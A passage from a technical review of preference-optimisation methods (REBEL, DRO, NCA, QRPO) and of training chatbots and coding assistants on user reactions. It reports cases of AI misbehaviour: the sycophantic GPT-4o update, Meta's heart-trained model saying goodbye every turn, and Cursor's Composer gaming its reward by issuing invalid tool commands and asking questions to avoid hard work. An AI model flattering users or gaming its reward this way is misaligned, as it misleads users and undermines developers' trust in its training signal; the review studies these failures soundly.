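A single threshold can also be wrong for a particular prompt. The birthday messages E to H scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, so with a threshold of 4, the two 4s have a weight of zero and the two 3s are labelled bad. If the model's usual birthday message would score 2, KTO lowers the probability of the two 3s even though they are better than what the model usually writes.

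### Why fitting a score directly is hard

A loss that uses the score itself could avoid both problems. The formula for the best policy already says how likely each response should become, so a developer could try to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta$ is the implied reward. With only one response, nothing cancels the partition function $Z(x)$.

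Leaving out $Z(x)$ doesn't work. Suppose the reference model can give only the four sky responses, each with probability 0.25, and $\beta = 1$. Without $Z(x)$, training would push the model to make D, which scores 1, about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and A about 1,100 times as likely, though probabilities can't exceed one. The correct amount to subtract from each score is $\log Z(x) = 5.93$. For the birthday prompt, under the same assumptions, it is 3.62.

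| Response | A | B | C | D | E, F | G, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Target for $h$ | 1.07 | 0.07 | −3.93 | −4.93 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Change in probability | × 2.9 | × 1.07 | × 0.02 | × 0.007 | × 1.5 | × 0.54 |

E should rise more than B, although B has the higher score, because B competes with a better response. No single threshold for all prompts would give this result.

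Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the problem by going back to two responses per prompt but keeping their scores. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big].$$

REBEL's loss has the same form as Whitfill and Slocum's loss for stated amounts of money, with the gap between two scores in place of the amount. It keeps the size of the gap but discards how high the scores are, so "A over B" and "C over D" have identical targets if their gaps are equal.

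In its original form, REBEL repeats this regression in rounds, each using new responses and the previous round's policy as the reference model. Gao and colleagues report that REBEL, using scores from a reward model, beat both PPO and DPO at summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Learning a value for each prompt

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) treats the missing term as something to learn. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network $V(x)$ alongside the policy to estimate $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the prompt. Both networks minimize

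$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

At the start, all implied rewards are zero, so the best $V$ for the sky question is the average score, 4. B scores 2 points above that, so training makes B more likely. As the policy changes, the best $V$ rises toward 5.93 and B's target falls from 2 toward 0.07.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the DRO loss has only one minimum, at the best policy and the correct $V$, if the data cover every response that the reference model can give, which real data never do. If the feedback is truly unpaired, with only one response per prompt, the loss can reach zero without any change to the policy, because $V(x)$ can memorize the score. DRO therefore works on such data only if $V$ generalizes across similar prompts.

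The DRO experiments don't test this case, because they used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. The researchers used DRO to train two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on GPT-4's scores. For comparison, they trained KTO on the same responses, labelling each one good if it scored above its batch's average and bad otherwise, without extra weight for extreme scores. With PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one.

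This is the most direct test of scores against thresholded labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. DRO received the full scores and also had a separate value for each prompt, while KTO had neither. The researchers tried three settings of $\beta$ for KTO, and the highest worked best, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap.

Another test suggests that learning a separate value for each prompt matters. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, but only 72.1% when it used a single value for the whole batch. KTO's reference point is also a single number per batch. DRO needed a second network for $V$ to get these results, though. When the policy and $V$ shared one network, the win rate fell below 58%.

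### Contrasting several scored responses

If a prompt has several scored responses, a developer can estimate the partition function from them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose two losses of this kind. Both start by turning the scores of $K$ responses into shares that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

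With $\alpha = 1$, the shares of A, B, C and D are 72.6%, 26.7%, 0.5% and 0.2%. A larger $\alpha$ makes the shares more equal.

InfoNCA trains the policy so that its implied rewards reproduce these shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{e^{\beta h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta h_j}}.$$

With two responses and $\alpha$ close to zero, the better response gets the whole share and the loss becomes DPO's. InfoNCA therefore extends DPO to keep the gaps between scores. Like DPO, it can let the likelihood of all the responses fall together.

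NCA removes this freedom by judging each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[w_i \log\sigma(\beta h_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\beta h_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises the response's probability and the second lowers it. They balance at $\beta h_i = \log(K w_i)$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this gives the targets in the table above. The best response has a share of at least $1/K$, so its target is never negative.

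The match is exact only because the four responses in the example are the only ones the reference model can produce. In practice, four responses are far too few to estimate the partition function reliably. The theory also requires the responses to come from the reference model, but the responses in UltraFeedback did not.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores. Human judges compared its answers with those of Zephyr, which was trained on one pair per prompt. GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores.

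| Training | Responses used per prompt | Wins against Zephyr | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against a random other (Zephyr) | 2 | | 7.34 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 4 | 58.1% | 7.22 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 48.1% | 7.38 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 56.9% | 7.63 |
| NCA | 4 | 59.4% | 7.52 |

"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" says its new losses, InfoNCA and NCA, use all the information in the scores. But when human judges compared responses, DPO with three pairs per prompt won nearly as often as NCA and slightly more often than InfoNCA, even though it ignores how far apart the scores are. The judges saw responses to MT-Bench's 80 prompts, which are too few to separate the three methods. Much of the gain in human judgements could come from training on more responses. The new losses have a clearer lead in MT-Bench scores, but GPT-4 assigned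 both those scores and the ones used for training.

NCA had a larger advantage over DPO on mathematics and code, where both trained on preference pairs without scores, so scores can't explain the gain. NCA raised a larger Mistral model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 56.3% to 57.9%, while DPO lowered it to 50.1%. Preferred responses in these tasks are often correct solutions, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to NCA making them more likely while DPO made them less likely.

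### Replacing a score with its quantile

Matrenok and colleagues' Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that the partition function $Z(x)$ can be computed exactly. The method relies on the fact that $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so $Z(x)$ depends only on the distribution of their scores. A developer who knew that distribution could calculate $Z(x)$ without listing any responses.

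The distribution of raw scores is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so QRPO replaces each score with its quantile:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

A quantile of 0.9 means that 90% of the reference model's own responses to the prompt score no higher. If ties are rare, 30% of those responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, half have one of at most 0.5, and so on. The quantiles therefore follow a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for every prompt, and the average becomes an integral with a simple answer:

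$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

This constant goes into the squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,202. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{q/\beta}/Z$:

| Quantile | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
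| Change in probability | × 0.006 | × 0.07 | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 10 |

Only responses that score in the top 23% of the reference model's responses become more likely. This threshold is like KTO's, but it adapts to each prompt, and each response has a finite target. If the model's usual answer to the sky question would earn a 4, A and B both have high quantiles and can both become more likely, even though B loses to A.

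Converting scores to quantiles also discards the gaps between them. If a quarter of the reference model's responses score above B, then B's quantile is 0.75 whether they score slightly or far higher. Matrenok and colleagues allow the quantile to be transformed further, for example to make the rewards follow a bell curve, and $Z$ is still easy to compute. But the developer chooses that shape, so it doesn't restore the original gaps.

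The formula fails when many responses tie. Suppose programs either pass or fail, and the reference model's programs pass 20% of the time. A failed program then has a quantile of 0.8, because 80% of programs do no better, and the formula would make it 1.35 times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for scores with few possible values. It estimates how often each value occurs, but they didn't test it.

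### How well QRPO works

To estimate quantiles, the developer samples responses from the reference model before training, scores them, and counts how many score no higher than each training response. The researchers compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length and needs no reference model. They trained 225 models with each method across two starting models, two chat datasets and a coding task, and chose the best settings using separate validation data.

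For chat, the scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model, which also labelled most of the pairs for DPO and SimPO. For programming problems from the website LeetCode, the score was the share of test cases that a program passed. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in the last row, the average share of test cases passed:

| Starting model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
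|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, though its lead over SimPO on chat was at most 3 points. The LeetCode result matters most to the argument for training without pairs, because a pass rate is naturally a score for a single response. QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases and DPO passed 30.2%. But the test set had only about 110 problems, and on the validation problems the two methods were nearly equal, at 31.6% and 31.7%.

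REBEL learned from the exact differences between scores but did no better than DPO in four of the five rows. This is evidence against the idea that DPO would do better if it used the size of those differences. However, the researchers kept the reference model fixed and generated no new responses during training, so they didn't test REBEL as Gao and colleagues designed it.

The chat results are weaker evidence about numeric scores than they appear. The Magpie-Air experiment used only one sampled reference response per prompt, so each quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. QRPO was in effect learning from binary labels. These labels are correct on average, since a response at the 90th percentile gets a 1 in 90% of cases, but each carries very little information. The UltraFeedback experiment used three reference responses per prompt,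 and the LeetCode experiment used 20.

More reference responses helped when the training responses also came from the reference model. They made little difference when a stronger model had written the training responses, because nearly all of those responses scored higher than the reference model's own.

The best chat runs also used very small values of $\beta$, down to 0.0003. At that value, with one reference response, the target for the implied reward is about 8 if the training response wins and about −3,300 if it loses. No training run gets near −3,300, so the target hardly limits how far probabilities fall. Matrenok and colleagues found that with $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, the better and worse responses in their data both became less likely, which is the drift they criticize in DPO. Models trained this way improved quickly and later got sharply worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better responses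 became more likely and the worse ones less likely, as the theory predicts. For large projects, they recommend this setting with several rounds of training, updating the reference model each round.

For the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO gave longer answers higher implied rewards, while QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. The researchers suspect that ArmoRM's scores, which were designed to resist length bias, lose this property when converted to preferences. That explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO, because QRPO's labels in this run were also binary. QRPO doesn't always keep answers short, either. On UltraFeedback, its Llama model won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, which suggests that its answers were much longer.

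QRPO has been used at large scale at least once. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes training with QRPO, first on scores from a reward model and then on verdicts from a language model acting as judge. QRPO performed about as well as DPO with 8 billion parameters and better with 70 billion. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next generation, describes returning to DPO for general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, mostly on newly written responses, and then using a self-distillation method for the models' charter.

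### Scores in online reinforcement learning

PPO and similar methods can use scores without the partition function because the policy writes the responses itself. The basic update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score, usually after subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt. When the responses come from the current policy, the baseline has no effect on average:

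$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

In online training, where the policy learns from responses it generates itself, a poor baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction. This is because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the policy can't make them all more likely at once. Richemond and colleagues point out that with stored responses from another model, the baseline's average effect is generally not zero, and a wrong baseline biases the policy. Methods for stored data therefore need the correct baseline for each prompt.

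PPO usually learns its baseline with another network. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. For the two example prompts, the results are:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E, F | G, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After group normalization | 1.18 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −1.18 | 1 | −1 |

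The scores are relative again. E, with a 4, gets a stronger push than B, with a 6. If every response in a group has the same score, none gets a push, whether they are all excellent or all terrible.

Losing the level does less harm here than in a stored preference pair. The group consists of the policy's own current responses, so a score above the average marks a response better than what the policy now writes, which is the comparison needed for training. Dividing by the standard deviation does more harm. A one-point difference between birthday messages counts about as much as a five-point difference between explanations of the sky. If scores reflected how much an improvement matters, this step would remove most of their information about which prompts matter more, which Whitfill and Slocum want to collect. Subtracting the average without dividing would keep that information.

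### Training on people's ratings

None of these experiments trained a policy directly on scores from people. GPT-4 scored the responses for DRO and noise contrastive alignment, and QRPO's scores came from ArmoRM or from running programs. Such scorers apply one standard to every response, but some people score more strictly than others. A squared loss treats the gap between a strict annotator's 5 and a generous one's 6 as a difference in quality. With $\beta = 1$, DRO's target would multiply the probability of the response with the 6 by a factor 2.7 times as large, even if that response is worse.

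Using QRPO with human ratings would also require people to rate the reference model's own responses, because QRPO needs scores for them on the same scale as the training data. A scale from 1 to 7 produces many ties, which require the untested version of the formula.

A developer can get around both problems by using regression to fit a reward model to the ratings, as Wang and colleagues did, and then training the policy on the model's scores. The reward model applies a single standard and can score any number of new responses. But the policy then learns from the reward model's estimates, including its mistakes, and the developer has to train the separate model that DPO was designed to avoid.

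## What can be learned from the reactions of product users?

People who use chatbots and coding assistants often judge single responses, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or by accepting a suggestion or typing over it. They rarely see a second response to compare, so the practical case for training without pairs is that it can use this feedback. But unlike paid annotators, who label every response on a list, users choose whether to react, and that choice depends on the response.

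### Who reacts, and why

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of reactions were positive, although they put the true share of satisfactory answers at 83%. Both figures come from their earlier description of their method. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

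A developer can't detect such a gap from the counts alone. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 100 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Half of the answers could be good, with 2% of users reacting in either case, or 90% could be good, with about 1.1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users reacting. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased reactions to UltraFeedback's responses, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the reactions was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough estimates of how readily users give each kind of reaction. Without those estimates, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting the estimates from the product's own feedback, but the counts in the example fit both explanations, so a developer would probably also need a sample of answers that someone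 has checked.

Dissatisfied users may be more likely to react than satisfied ones. KTO's class weights can largely compensate if this difference is the same factor on every topic, but not if the factor varies, for example because people complain about broken code but ignore a dull poem.

Differences in strictness are also harder to correct for among users than among paid annotators, because a user who reacts to only two or three answers provides too little data to estimate how strict they are.

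Some reactions apply only to the person who gave them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints that users wrote during real conversations and used a language model to pick out those that should apply to anyone asking the same question. It picked 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. If the user had clicked thumbs down instead, the label would have counted against a good recipe.

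### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million responses, 10% of which had a heart, to predict whether a user would add one. It labelled responses without a heart 0, so a response that a user liked but didn't mark counted the same as a bad one.

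A model trained this way learns when people press the heart as well as what they like. Users often add a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Still, across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

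Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
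| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new reward caused the 28% rise in hearts. However, the test measured success by the same signal the model had trained on. Responses became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, but that correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

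The lack of a second response seems to have been a minor problem. In a separate test, Han and colleagues took an Anthropic dataset of preference pairs, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. User reactions are difficult to learn from because users choose which responses to mark and leave others unmarked. The test did not include these problems, since its labels came from annotators' comparisons.

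### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also found that users' reactions can reward a model for a pleasing manner. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

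In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

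This explanation is plausible, since the helpfulness score in Meta's experiment also fell as the weight on hearts rose. But OpenAI gives no results comparing the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy the reward caused.

The case gives clearer evidence about testing. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's tests of this kind use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. If people react well to flattery, a test based on their reactions will favour it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted well.

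### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants get a reaction without asking for one, because a programmer has to do something with each suggestion. The editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described in September 2025 how the company trains it on acceptances. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

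$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Changing the two rewards moves this threshold.

The training method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects users' reactions and updates the model. The data for the next update is ready 1.5 to 2 hours after each release. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that it wrote better code.

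Almost every suggestion shown gets a label this way, so the labels don't depend on which users choose to react. Developers still have to decide what counts as a rejection. Cursor's reward discourages any suggestion that the user doesn't accept. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. It excludes cases where the programmer keeps typing, since these are less likely to indicate frustration.

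Acceptance is also weak evidence of correctness. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students an assistant that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the errors, but a training signal based on acceptance would still count those errors as good suggestions. On average, students accepted 17.1 suggestions with the tab key and left them unchanged, and accepted another 17.7 but edited them immediately. A system that records only the key press would count both kinds as successes. Professional programmers may check suggestions more carefully.

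*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, with rewards derived from users' later responses to its work. In a test with users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model's response time also fell by 10.3%, so the drop in dissatisfied messages could partly reflect speed.

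Composer also learned to exploit cases that received no label. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later the model began to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. Giving silence a reward of zero makes sense for Tab, which should often stay silent, but it let Composer avoid difficult work.

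### What users write back

A user's next message can be more informative than a click. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training on 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A language model judged what each reply implied about the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of the exchanges neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually went straight to their next request when the assistant had done well, so many of the exchanges labelled neutral probably reflect approval.

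The Qwen Team adapted KTO to these labels. It treated the assistant's work on each request as a separate example, applied a KTO loss to the positive and negative examples, and trained the model to imitate the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the resulting model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate every example. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

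Training the model to imitate everything gave an average score of 41.8% across three versions of SWE-bench, and leaving out the negative examples lowered it to 37.2%. The assistant's failed work evidently still contained useful code. The gain from KTO therefore probably came from pushing the model away from specific failures while it kept learning from the rest. The experiment didn't include training on pairs, so it doesn't show whether single labels were the best use of these sessions.

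Users' written complaints can also show what to fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise responses from real conversations, both with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge decided whether each problem was resolved, and its verdicts on these conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. The pattern also held on responses with deliberately inserted errors, where agreement was high and the large model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%.

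The researchers then looked at cases with inserted errors where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the error. When an AI judge compared the large model's two revisions, it chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. A developer who evaluates user feedback only with an AI judge could therefore wrongly conclude that the feedback is useless.

### Showing users two responses

A company can also show users two responses and ask which is better, as OpenAI sometimes does in ChatGPT. This avoids the problem of strictness, and DPO can use the result directly. But some users will click at random, and the company can't check each choice or give users test questions.

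Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two responses from models of unequal strength. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

If a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model with probability $\mu = 0.74$, they should choose it about 37 times in 50 comparisons, while a random clicker should choose it about 25 times. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users. The developer then drops the least attentive users' choices. To keep the problem solvable, Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and equal for everyone. Without this assumption, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully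 attentive with $\mu = 0.6$ or mostly guessing with $\mu = 1$.

They tested this with 400 simulated users, whose careful choices came from a reward model and whose careless ones were random. Training on the most attentive 80% raised DPO's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 points in four settings. The gap between the two models matters:

| Chance that careful users prefer the stronger model | DPO on all choices | DPO after filtering | DPO with attentiveness known |
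|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

With equally good models, careful and careless users look alike, and filtering doesn't help.

The method detects random clicking but not shared bias. If the stronger model is also more flattering, users who choose it for its flattery will appear attentive, while the filter will treat a careful user who consistently prefers the weaker model's plainer style as careless and remove that user's choices. Comparisons therefore address strictness and unmarked responses better than they address tone.

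### Learning one person's preferences

Differences between users are useful for adapting a model to one of them. C-BPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, does this with binary labels but without thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It treats texts the user has written as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones.

Other people's texts aren't really bad, however. A headline by another journalist still shows how to write a headline, and penalizing it can make the model worse at the task. Ma and colleagues therefore treat these texts as a mixture, in which a share $\alpha$ fits the user's preferences and the rest doesn't. Let $N_{\text{others}}$ be the average loss from labelling other people's texts bad, and $N_{\text{user}}$ the average loss from labelling the user's own texts bad. The loss on the part that truly doesn't fit is then

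$$\frac{N_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,N_{\text{user}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

C-BPO adds this to the ordinary loss on the user's texts and replaces negative values with zero. The best $\alpha$ is higher when the user writes much like everyone else.

The researchers tested the method with Mistral-7B on five writing tasks and measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user had actually written. These are the scores on ROUGE-1, where 1 is the maximum:

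| Method | News headlines | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.203 | 0.319 |
| KTO | 0.191 | 0.298 |
| BCO | 0.197 | 0.315 |
| C-BPO | 0.215 | 0.353 |

KTO and BCO did worse than plain fine-tuning on all five tasks by this measure, and C-BPO did better. KTO and BCO treat every text labeled "bad" as actually bad, which is a mistake when the label only means that someone else wrote the text.

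Meta's responses without hearts pose a similar problem, since they mix answers that users liked with ones they didn't. The same correction might help, but its standard form assumes that the marked examples are typical of everything users like. Responses with hearts aren't, because people give hearts mostly to warm messages and goodbyes.
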